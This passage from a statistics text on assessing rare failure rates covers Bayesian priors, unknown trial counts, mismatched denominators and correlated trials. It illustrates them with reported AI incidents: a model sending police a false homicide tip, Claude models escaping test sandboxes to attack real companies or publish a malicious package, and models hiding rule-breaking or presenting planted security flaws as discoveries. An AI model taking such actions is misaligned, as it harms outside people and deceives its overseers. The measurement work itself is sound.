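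Salako and Muhammad expected readers to find this too conservative, but called that reaction misguided. In their view, the method can only be as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow, and a guarantee of zero shows that the evidence was too weak to rule out an unfavourable conclusion. To avoid that result, the assessor needs at least a third range and evidence that the software is probably very reliable but not perfect.

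Even three ranges may not be enough. Suppose the middle range in the reactor example ended at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. After one failure, all the probability for that range could be concentrated at 1 in 1,000, where the next 46 demands have a 4.5% chance of producing a failure. No number of further successes would rule this out, so the software could never reach the 99% target. The same happens whenever the middle range extends above about 1 in 4,600.

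The defence is logically sound, because zero is a lower bound and not an estimate of how well the software works. But a bound of zero describes the evidence poorly. After one failure in 10,000 demands, an exact 95% confidence interval rules out any failure rate above about 1 in 1,800 without using a prior. The zero comes from how little the assessor was willing to state, so anyone who reports it should also list the stated beliefs.

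*Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) makes a broader criticism. Popov studied safety systems that run two independent programs and fail only if both fail at once. To be cautious, earlier researchers had assumed that the second program was either perfect or failed whenever the first did. Popov found that calculations based on this assumption remain conservative as long as there are no failures. After a failure, they may become too optimistic, or too pessimistic to be useful. Popov also doubted that anyone could argue convincingly for such an unusual prior. When a system falls short of its target, the assessor can't tell whether the system is unreliable or the method is too cautious.

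Salako and Muhammad accept that how cautious a prior is depends on what is being calculated. The worst prior for predicting the next 46 demands isn't the worst one for setting an upper limit on the failure rate. Both calculations also assume that the demands are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped that assumption and found cases where a test with no failures gives less confidence than a test with a few. One plausible reason is that a long run of successes can also be a sign that the tests were too similar.

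Incomplete failure records can also undermine a cautious calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can brake when it shouldn't or fail to brake when it should. If the log doesn't distinguish between these failures, an assessor who tries to interpret it conservatively can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

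## When the number of trials is unknown

Even the most cautious calculations so far assumed the number of trials was known, but real failure reports often leave it out. For example, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the company's account of the incident doesn't include how many times the model could have done something similar.

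### The false tip in Philadelphia

The model was taking part in an automated test that Anthropic described as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In one run, the model opened a page that described a real killing and had a police tip form. It wrote in the form that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", although the page described no suspect, and submitted it with the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them in October. They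 then found it in their records, marked as spam.

Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts such behaviour into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared.

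The closest thing to a trial count is a description of Anthropic's usual method. Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한 모델 행동 보고서*, a Korean summary of the report, explains that the company runs an evaluation task hundreds to thousands of times because a model does it slightly differently each time. This describes evaluations in general, so the random-webpage test may have had more or fewer trials.

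If "hundreds to thousands" means 100 to 10,000 runs, the lower limit of the 95% interval for the rate of false tips could be from 1 in 3,950 to 1 in 395,000. There is no upper limit, because the tip is better read as a report of at least one failure. Anthropic was still searching its records when it published and had found other cases in the same category. In a related test, Claude was supposed to fill out forms and stop before the last step, but it mistakenly submitted them "several times", according to a passage quoted in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The number of known failures is therefore one if we count only false murder tips, and at least 20 if we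 count every sensitive form.

A much smaller test with a known number of runs can be more informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network while leaving it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 10% to 36%. This interval has both a lower and an upper limit, but it applies only to that test, in which the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

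### Why one count can't separate the rate from the number of trials

Because the Poisson formula depends only on the product np, a count of failures is evidence only about that product, which is the expected number of failures. One deletion is as likely in 10,000 trials at the critic's rate as in 1,000,000 trials at the developer's rate. Statisticians call n and p *non-identifiable* here, meaning that different pairs of values predict the same data equally well.

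After one failure in n trials, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.0253/n to 5.57/n. If n could be anything from 1,000 to 10,000,000, the rate could be as low as 1 in 395 million or as high as 1 in 180. The highest of these rates is 2.2 million times the lowest, compared with 220 times when n is known.

Repeating the test would help in some fields. In 1988, Adrian Raftery published a method for estimating an unknown n from several counts, such as repeated counts of the same wild animal population. It works because the variance of a binomial count is np(1 − p), which is 1 − p times its average, where p is the chance of counting each animal. If an observer sees half the animals each time, the variance is half the average, so the spread of the counts can be used to estimate p.

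This ratio is useless for failures as rare as the assistant's. It is 0.9999 at the critic's rate and 0.999999 at the developer's, and telling those two numbers apart would take hundreds of millions of repeated tests. Information about n therefore has to come from a source other than the failures.

### Santoro's denominator argument

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that a count of harms without a denominator is "uninterpretable". Suppose reported AI harms double in a year. The systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them twice as much, or detecting and reporting failures better. These explanations call for very different policies, and the count alone doesn't show which is correct.

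Santoro treats self-driving cars as the exception because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Other fields have no equivalent to miles driven. For example, nearly every large US employer uses software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences, because employers and vendors don't have to disclose the number.

A hospital could reasonably calculate an AI system's failure rate per output, per clinician response to a recommendation, or per patient encounter in which the system is active. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same harms would give very different rates depending on the denominator.

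The developer and the critic could make the same mistake. Suppose the developer's 1 in 1,000,000 is a rate per response, the critic's 1 in 10,000 is a rate per working session, and a typical session contains 100 responses. Then the two figures describe the same failure rate.

Santoro is right that a bare count can't produce a rate or show a trend, but it can still help test a particular claim, so "uninterpretable" is too strong. One genuine failure disproves a claim of "never", however many trials there were. Whatever the number of trials, a report of at least one failure can't favour the developer's rate over a higher one. An observer who doesn't know the number of trials may still know that it was below some figure, which is sometimes enough to judge the claim.

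### The verdict at each plausible number of trials

One way to use that partial knowledge is to calculate the result for every plausible n and see whether the verdict changes. For a report of exactly one failure, the Bayes factor for the critic's rate against the developer's is 100 × exp(−0.000099 × n). On Kass and Raftery's scale:

- below about 16,000 trials, the report is strong evidence for the critic's rate;
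- at about 46,500 trials, it favours neither;
- above about 77,000 trials, it is strong evidence for the developer's rate.

A less than fivefold change in n can reverse the conclusion. If the assistant certainly had fewer than 16,000 trials, it doesn't matter whether it had 2,000 or 12,000, but a plausible range of 10,000 to 100,000 is too wide to support a conclusion without more information.

Near the crossing point of 46,500 trials, small errors in the number of trials have large effects on the Bayes factor, which is 10 to 1 for the critic at 23,250 trials and 100 to 1 for the developer at 93,000.

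A report of at least one failure is less sensitive to errors in n. Its Bayes factor is above 20 for fewer than about 51,000 trials and stays above 3 until about 405,000. An error in n can make the evidence look stronger or weaker than it is, but can't change which hypothesis it supports.

The frequentist version of this approach uses the largest plausible n. The p-value after one failure rises with the number of trials, so the largest n gives the result most favourable to the developer. If the claim is rejected at that n, it would also be rejected at every smaller n. For example, if a critic can show that the assistant had at most 30,000 trials, the p-value is at most 0.03, and a tester can reject the claim at the 5% level without knowing the exact number.

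The ceiling on the number of trials may itself be uncertain. If the method used to set it has a 1% chance of producing a figure that is too low, the tester can add 0.01 to the p-value. This raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.04, which is still below 0.05. The addition is cautious because it assumes that the test wrongly rejects the claimed rate every time the ceiling is too low.

A developer who wants to show that the assistant is safe needs a lower bound on the number of trials, whereas the critic needs an upper bound. After exactly one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5.57/n, which is highest at the smallest plausible n. The developer also needs a complete count of failures, because this limit applies only if there was exactly one.

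An upper limit on the number of trials can be enough to test a claimed failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Suppose a developer had claimed that such break-ins happen once in 1,000,000 runs. Even if all 141,000 transcripts were trials, the expected number of break-ins would be only 0.14, and the chance of three or more would be about 0.0004.

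Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, 9.2 million trials would produce about nine break-ins on average, so the claimed rate would look believable. The result therefore depends on the upper limit chosen for the number of trials, which in turn depends on how many transcripts offered a real opportunity to fail. The very low p-value is also valid only if the trials were independent. All four incidents happened in tests that the same partner had built and accidentally connected to the internet, so they are closer to one mistake than to four separate failures.

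When the plausible range for n is very wide, calculating the p-value from the largest n is of little use. With a ceiling of 10,000,000 trials, the p-value for the assistant is above 0.9999, so no single failure could count against the developer's claim. Using the largest n protects against wrongly rejecting that claim, but it ignores the possibility that n was much smaller.

### Averaging over the number of trials

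A Bayesian can handle an unknown n by giving each possible value a probability and averaging the likelihood over those values. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of n might spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from a lowest value L to a highest value H. The range from 1,000 to 10,000 then gets the same probability as 10,000 to 100,000. For a report of exactly one failure, the average can be calculated in three steps.

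1. Under this distribution, the probability density of n is 1/(n × ln(H/L)).
2. The likelihood of exactly one failure is np × exp(−np). Multiplying it by the density cancels the n in front and leaves p × exp(−np)/ln(H/L).
3. Integrating over n from L to H gives the averaged likelihood:

(exp(−Lp) − exp(−Hp)) / ln(H/L).

The Bayes factor is the value of this expression at the critic's rate divided by its value at the developer's rate, and the logarithms cancel. For a range of 1,000 to 10,000,000 trials, the numerator is exp(−0.1) − exp(−1,000), or 0.905, and the denominator is exp(−0.001) − exp(−10), or 0.999. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.91, so the report is almost no evidence for either rate. An observer who gave the critic's rate a 5% probability should lower it only to 4.6%.

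The same happens with other wide ranges. If p is far above 1/H and far below 1/L, the first exponential is close to 1 and the second is close to 0, so the likelihood is about 1/ln(H/L), which doesn't depend on p. As the range widens, the likelihood becomes flat over more failure rates, and a single failure doesn't favor any of them over the others. This happens because exactly one failure is most likely when n is near 1/p, and a belief spread evenly on a logarithmic scale gives as much weight to numbers of trials around 10,000 as to those around 1,000,000. In this limit, Santoro's argument holds almost exactly, because the observer's beliefs about the failure rate hardly change.

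Although the likelihood is flat, different rates imply very different values of n after the report. The table divides the range of n into four parts, each with a 25% probability before the report. For each part, it shows the probability after the report under each rate, and the Bayes factor if somebody later found that n was in that part.

| Number of trials | Probability after the report, if the critic is right | Probability after the report, if the developer is right | Bayes factor within this range |
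|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 59% | 0.9% | 60 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 41% | 8.5% | 4.3 |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 54% | 0.00008 |
| 1,000,000 to 10,000,000 | almost 0 | 37% | 10^−43 |

A complete check found only one deletion, so people can't have used the assistant much if the critic is right, and probably used it more than 100,000 times if the developer is right. The Bayes factor of 0.91 therefore shows how weak the evidence is for an observer who doesn't know n. In three of the four parts of the range, knowing n would make the evidence strong for one side. A careful analyst would publish the Bayes factor at each n as well as the average.

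Averaged over the widest range of trial counts, the probability of at least one failure is 0.80 at the critic's rate and 0.31 at the developer's. The Bayes factor is therefore 2.6, which raises the same observer's probability for the critic's rate from 5% to about 12%.

The Bayes factor depends mostly on the top of the range of possible trial counts. Lowering the bottom from 1,000 trials to one leaves the factor at 2.6, while raising the top from ten million to a billion lowers it to 1.6. A critic who relies on a report that at least one failure occurred therefore has good reason to look for evidence that usage was limited.

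#### The distribution for n is a prior too

Averaging over n requires a prior, and as with any prior, the result depends on the choice. If the observer spreads belief evenly over n instead of over its logarithm, the range from 1,000,000 to 10,000,000 gets 90% of the probability because it contains 90% of the possible values. The Bayes factor for exactly one failure then falls from 0.91 to 0.01, which is 100 to 1 in favour of the developer.

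The logarithmic version seems to better describe not knowing how widely people used a product. An outsider who can't tell whether people used it thousands or millions of times has no reason to consider millions far more likely. Raftery's 1988 method uses an equivalent weighting, with each n weighted in proportion to 1/n. But the developer of a popular product could reasonably reply that outsiders know more than that, and then the argument should be about evidence of usage, not about which distribution is more neutral.

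The average also assumes that n and the failure rate are unrelated, which may not be true. Companies might give a risky assistant to only a few testers, or customers might stop using one that makes mistakes. In either case, low usage would be a sign of a higher failure rate.

### The error of plugging in a best guess

Treating a best guess for n as a known figure can turn almost no evidence into very strong evidence, even when the guess is not biased towards either side. The middle of the range from 1,000 to 10,000,000, on a logarithmic scale, is 100,000. Exactly one failure in 100,000 trials gives a Bayes factor of 0.005, or about 200 to 1 for the developer. Averaging over the whole range gives 0.91, which is almost no evidence either way.

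This happens because the critic's rate makes exactly one failure likely only when n is well below 100,000. Choosing n = 100,000 excludes every case in which the critic's explanation works, though those cases make up nearly half of the range. The table shows the same error for two narrower ranges.

| Range of n | Best guess | Exactly one: best guess | Exactly one: average | At least one: best guess | At least one: average |
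|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 10,000 | 37 | 9.6 | 64 | 29 |
| 1,000 to 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.91 | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 to 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10^−41 | 0.00005 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

For exactly-one reports, using the best guess for the number of trials overstates the evidence every time, whichever side it favors. In the narrower ranges, the best guess at least favors the same side as the average, because most of the plausible values favor that side. The difference is smaller for at-least-one reports, and in the last row the best guess slightly understates the evidence.

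Averaging the Bayes factors themselves is also wrong. The correct method averages the probability of the report separately for each rate, then divides one average by the other. Over the widest range, the Bayes factor for exactly one failure falls from about 91 at 1,000 trials almost to zero, and its average of about 20 overstates the evidence for the critic. That average ignores how unlikely the case with a Bayes factor of 91 is under the developer's rate, which predicts only a 0.1% chance of a failure in 1,000 trials.

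A careless analyst could therefore start from the same report and the same beliefs about n and get odds of 200 to 1 for the developer or 20 to 1 for the critic, when the correct odds are close to even. Anyone quoting a Bayes factor for a failure report should state whether the number of trials was counted or guessed.

### Narrowing the range with usage figures

Companies seldom publish how many times a system could have failed in a particular way, but outsiders can often estimate this from other figures. Suppose the developer of the file-deleting assistant has announced that it has about 5,000 customers. A critic estimates that each customer has given the assistant around 20 tasks, and that it had access to files in a third of them. Multiplying these figures gives about 33,000 trials.

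Each number could be wrong. Suppose the number of customers could be out by a factor of two in either direction, the tasks per customer by a factor of four, and the share with file access by a factor of three. If all three erred the same way, the total could be out by a factor of 24. Independent errors partly cancel, though, and their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

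√((ln 2)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 3)²) = 1.90.

Since exp(1.90) is about 6.7, a reasonable range for n is 33,000 divided or multiplied by 6.7, or roughly 5,000 to 220,000.

Whether that is good enough depends on the report. If a user has posted about one deletion, we know only that there was at least one. The Bayes factor is then 79 at the bottom of the range and 5 at the top, with an average of about 16, so it counts against the developer's claim throughout. If an auditor has checked every trial and found exactly one deletion, the Bayes factor runs from 61 to 1 for the critic to about 30 million to 1 for the developer. The average is 3.2, but the dispute is still mostly about n. An auditor who could check every trial would presumably know how many there were, so an exact count of deletions with an uncertain n should be less common than a user's complaint with a rough estimate of usage.

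Usage figures are more useful for judging the developer's claim when a product has very few or very many users. If a company gave an early version to 50 testers who each ran at most 200 tasks, there were at most 10,000 trials, and a report of a single deletion is strong evidence against the claim. If the assistant has millions of daily users, a 100-fold uncertainty in the number of trials doesn't matter, because a report of at least one deletion would be weak evidence anywhere in that range.

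These estimates need to cover the right period and product. A company's total customers today may far outnumber those who had used the assistant before the failure. Headline figures also tend to combine several models and ways of using them, so they are more useful as upper bounds on n than as estimates of it.

The number of trials can sometimes be estimated from another type of failure whose rate is known. Suppose earlier tests show that the assistant misnames a file once in every 1,000 tasks with file access, and the same log contains 300 misnamed files. The number of trials is then about 300 × 1,000, or 300,000, give or take about 11% from chance alone. With that many trials, the expected number of deletions is 0.3 at the developer's rate and 30 at the critic's. This estimate assumes that the misnaming rate is the same in everyday use as in the tests and that the log records every misnamed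 file. If the log recorded only half of them, the true number of trials would be about 600,000.

The developer could settle most of this without publishing detailed records. It could say that the assistant had between 200,000 and 500,000 trials before the failure, which would reveal little about the business. Every value in that range is far above 46,500 trials, the point at which a report of exactly one failure switches from favoring one rate to favoring the other. For the false tip in Philadelphia, knowing even the order of magnitude of the number of random-webpage runs would let outsiders put a lower limit on how often Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in testing.

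## Log counts that overstate the opportunities to fail

An exact usage figure can still overstate the number of trials if it includes entries where the assistant had no chance to fail. Suppose the assistant's log has 1,000,000 entries, and an auditor checks them all and finds exactly one deletion. If every entry was a trial, the Bayes factor for the critic's rate over the developer's is about 10^−41, which overwhelmingly supports the developer's rate. But if the assistant had access to files in only 1% of the entries, there were only 10,000 trials, and the Bayes factor is 37, which favors the critic's rate.

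The difference comes from the 990,000 entries without file access. Each real success lowers the Bayes factor slightly, but an entry without file access should leave it unchanged, because a deletion is impossible there whichever rate is true. Counting all 990,000 as successes multiplies the Bayes factor by about 3 × 10^−43.

This mistake always favours the developer. If a user had reported the deletion and nobody had checked for others, the inflated count would still lower the Bayes factor from 64 to 1.6 and raise the p-value from 0.01 to 0.63.

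An auditor can correct the count by sampling the log instead of classifying all million entries. Suppose they pick 500 at random and find that the assistant had file access in five. The exact 95% interval for the share with access is about 0.3% to 2.3%, or roughly 3,000 to 23,000 trials. Given exactly one deletion, the Bayes factor against the developer's claim is about 72 at the lower end of that range and 10 at the upper end. The result would favour the claim only if the assistant had file access in more than 4.65% of the entries.

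### Deciding what counts as an opportunity

File access is a broad definition of an opportunity to delete files. An analyst might instead count only tasks where the assistant also had permission to delete, or where deleting something would have helped it finish. Either restriction leaves fewer trials, and so a higher failure rate.

Anthropic searched Claude Mythos 5's training episodes for cases in which the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These made up about 0.025% of all episodes. The behaviour was concentrated in certain interactive computer and website tasks, where the share was 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late in training. Someone planning to let the model operate websites would learn more from these higher figures.

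The analyst needs to define what counts as a trial before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise they may be tempted to exclude successes as too easy while keeping the failure, and excluding every success this way would leave one trial and a failure rate of 100%.

Repeated entries can also inflate the count. A script that sends the assistant the same greeting every minute to check whether it is online adds 525,600 entries a year. An app may also resend a request when the connection drops. If the app retrieves a stored answer, the second entry is a copy and should not count as a trial. If the model runs again, the second entry is a new trial, but its result probably resembles the first.

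Logs can also duplicate failures. If one deletion appears in three log entries, someone who counts entries will record three failures instead of one. In 100,000 trials, that would lower the p-value from 0.095 to 0.00015 and make a weak result look decisive.

### Units that differ between the claim and the count

As in Santoro's hospital example, one record can produce several failure rates. Suppose an assistant's log contains one deletion across 5,000 users, 50,000 conversations, 1,000,000 completions and 500 million tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model produces). Depending on the count, the deletion rate ranges from 1 in 5,000 users to 1 in 500 million tokens.

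All four are correct, but mixing them leads to errors. Suppose the developer claims one deletion per 1,000,000 *conversations*. Someone who tests the claim against the 1,000,000 completions will expect one deletion and get a p-value of 0.63. The right count for this claim is the 50,000 conversations, which gives 0.05 expected deletions and a p-value just under 0.05.

Several units can appear in one document. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave rates for earlier versions of the model per completion, per interaction, per transcript and per training episode:

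- The model tried to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions.
- It was clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002% of completions, for example by planting security flaws in software and presenting them as flaws it had found.
- It broke a rule and tried to hide this in less than 0.001% of interactions. Automated monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.
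- It tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%.

Readers can't rank these behaviours by comparing the percentages, because some are per completion and others are per transcript. The ceiling for clear dishonesty is 0.0002% of completions, or 1 in 500,000. If a transcript contained 50 completions on average, that would be about 1 in 10,000 transcripts, which is 100 times as high as one in a million transcripts. Comparing the two figures without converting them would give a ratio of only two.

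The average also includes many completions that gave the model little reason to misbehave. Anthropic found that attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked access it needed or when a fault stopped it from finishing its task. If 1% of completions involved such an obstacle and all the attempts occurred in those completions, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean a rate of 1% among them. Anthropic also warned that cover-ups might be more common where the possibility was more salient.

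### When the claim uses the same inflated unit

An inflated denominator doesn't distort the test if the developer's claim uses it too. Let N be the number of log entries, q the share that were real opportunities, and p the failure rate per entry. The expected count is

N × p = (q × N) × (p/q).

The left side counts every entry, while the right side counts only the opportunities and raises the failure rate to match. With 1,000,000 entries, a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000,000 per entry and a q of 1%, both sides give one expected deletion. The p-value is therefore the same either way, and so is the Bayes factor if the critic's rate is also per entry.

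The claim is just less useful, because a person asking the assistant to tidy a folder wants to know the risk for that kind of task, which is 1 in 10,000 here. The developer could also halve the published rate by adding a popular chat feature that can't touch files, without making the assistant any safer.

The test also assumes that the mix of requests stays the same. If the share of entries involving files rose from 1% to 5%, a million entries should produce five deletions rather than one.

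A rate per completion can also hide differences between models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions in under 0.01% of completions, and described this rate as comparable to that of Mythos 5. It later gave both models simulated coding tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in about 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%. The two measurements cover somewhat different behaviours, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who saw only the first would have had no reason to expect a fourfold difference in the second.

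### Trials that fail together

Even if every task in a log was an opportunity to fail, the log can contain less information than the same number of independent tasks would. If the assistant misreads one user's folder structure, it may make the same mistake in all of that user's tasks, but the Poisson formula treats those tasks as independent.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*. Suppose the trials come in clusters of m, such as m tasks from each user, and the correlation between any two results in a cluster is r. The variance of the number of failures in a cluster is

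m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The first term is the variance for independent trials, and the second adds the covariance between each pair. The factor in square brackets, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the number of independent trials that would yield an equally precise estimate of the failure rate.

For very rare failures, r is approximately the chance that a second trial in a cluster fails if the first one did. The design effect is therefore roughly the total number of failures to expect in a cluster after finding one. The table shows its effect on 1,000,000 trials from 10,000 users with 100 tasks each.

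| Correlation (r) | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | about 503,000 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | about 92,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

A small correlation matters a lot in large clusters. These equivalents describe the precision of an estimated rate and are only a rough guide to the chance of seeing at least one failure.

#### Counting clusters on both sides

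If failures come in clusters, the numerator and denominator should both count clusters. In the extreme case, all of a user's 100 tasks succeed or fail together. Suppose one of the 10,000 users loses files in every task. Counting tasks gives 100 failed tasks in 1,000,000, which is the same rate as 1 affected user in 10,000. Dividing the 100 failed tasks by 10,000 users gives 1 in 100, which is 100 times too high. Dividing the one affected user by 1,000,000 tasks gives 1 in 1,000,000, which is 100 times too low and happens to match the developer's claim.

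Counting both failures and trials by task gives the right failure rate but far too much confidence in it. At the developer's claimed rate, the chance of 100 or more deletions in 1,000,000 independent trials is below 10^−158. Counting by user instead gives one failure in 10,000 trials and a p-value of 0.01.

Clustering can also make a single report stronger evidence against the claim. At the developer's claimed rate, a million independent trials have a 63% chance of producing at least one deletion. If each user's tasks all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 1%, because the same expected number of failures is concentrated among fewer users. An auditor can check for clustering by looking at the affected user's other tasks. If the other 99 went well, a correlation close to 1 is very unlikely.

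#### Clean records under dependence

Dependence is most misleading when nothing has gone wrong. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each result can depend on the one before. The overall failure rate is x, and the chance that one failure follows another is λ. After a success, the chance of failure is (1 − λ)x/(1 − x), so the probability of n successes in a row is

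(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1).

If λ equals x, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, the first result determines all the others, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − x however long the test, and more testing provides no further evidence.

Less extreme values of λ also have large effects. If the critic is right about the assistant and its trials are independent, the chance of 1,000,000 trials without a deletion is about 4 × 10^−44. If λ is instead 0.99, deletions come in runs of 100 on average, and that chance rises to 37%.

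Salako and Zhao applied the model to a safety target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, taken from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. They imagined assessors who gave a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests and 5% to negative correlation, and calculated the lowest confidence in the target consistent with those beliefs. At first, this cautious figure stayed close to the ordinary one, which assumes independence. As successful tests accumulated, the ordinary figure rose towards 100%, while the cautious one grew more slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero.

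The fall occurs because a longer clean record increasingly favours perfect correlation over independence. At any fixed failure rate above zero, independent trials become less likely to produce a clean record as their number grows, while perfectly correlated trials remain just as likely to produce one. In practice, the tests might all have been unusually easy, or the people running them might have failed to recognise failures. Doubts about negative correlation made no visible difference.

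This is a worst case, and one result is unlikely to determine a million results for unrelated users. Such dependence is more plausible within a single conversation or a set of nearly identical tests. Salako and Zhao derive their bounds only for records without failures. They report preliminary results in which the two calculations agree much better if the assessor gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero.

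#### Dependence in tests of AI agents

Repeated sampling from the same situation produces dependent trials. Anthropic took a record of Mythos 5 attacking real systems, interrupted it at many points, and asked the model whether its actions might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged that they might in 13% of answers immediately after dangerous actions and 17% after other actions. Anthropic noted that more answers from the same points would add little precision, because answers about the same action are highly correlated.

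Dependence also affects how long misbehaviour lasts. Another Claude model broke into a company's systems during a test, then realised that the company was real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed up to 10 actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If successive stretches of 10 actions were independent, the model would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance would stay at 5.5%. Anthropic did not know which case was closer to the truth.

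Separate runs can also influence each other. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the hacking exercise mentioned earlier 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them as part of one sustained line of activity. One agent left public instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

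Only 8% of the 122 runs contained such an action, although dividing the 19 actions by the number of runs would give 16%. The 8% is also an average over models with very different rates. Such actions occurred in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5, one of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 across the other five models.

The 95% interval of 10% to 36% given earlier for Mythos 5 is probably too narrow, because it treats the 43 runs as independent. With a design effect of 3, chosen only for illustration, the 43 runs would contain about as much information as 14 independent runs with three failures, and the interval would be about 5% to 51%.

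### Anthropic's 2026 review

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models produced three very different denominators within two months. The search began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which took place across six runs, among 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

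All the incidents occurred in exercises where Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a real company's application after losing its intended target.

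In August, Anthropic found more transcripts with internet access that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside machine. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. These included training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs from subagents, the helper agents that a model launches. Anthropic closely reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses.

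The September report also describes a simulated version of the exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

| Failures | Denominator | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs with possible internet access | 2.1 per 100,000 | How many separate incidents came out of this much testing? |
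| 6 runs | the same 141,006 runs | 4.3 per 100,000 | How often did such a run include a break-in? |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 8.3 per billion | How rare were known incidents in everything Anthropic searched? |
| Severely harmful runs | 150 simulated runs of Mythos 5 | 82% | How often does this model cause harm when it can't succeed within the rules? |

The highest rate in the table is about 100 million times the lowest. Chance explains very little of this difference. The exact 95% interval for three incidents in 141,006 runs is 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000, a 14-fold range. Switching from July's denominator to September's lowers the rate about 2,600-fold.

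The July denominator is better for estimating risk, because a model without internet access can't break into an outside system. But it may include runs in which Claude never had a working connection, and it leaves out the transcripts found in August. Dividing all four incidents by 141,006 would be wrong, because the fourth came from outside the July set.

The figure of 2.1 per 100,000 also mixes units, because it divides incidents by runs. Dividing the runs that had a failure by all runs gives 4.3 per 100,000, but the four Opus 4.7 runs shared an exercise, a target and a mistake, so they are not four independent failures. An incident rate would instead divide incidents by the number of distinct exercises. If each exercise had been run 1,000 times, there would have been 141 exercises, and three incidents would be a rate of about 2%.

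The 481 million figure is far too large to use as the denominator of a failure rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and a single task may appear several times if the model used subagents. The figure does show how thoroughly Anthropic searched. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls it "the number to take away" and uses it to illustrate how much work it takes to find such incidents.

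The number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that models used various other sandbox misconfigurations without compromising any outside system. Including those cases would raise every rate based on the real evaluations.

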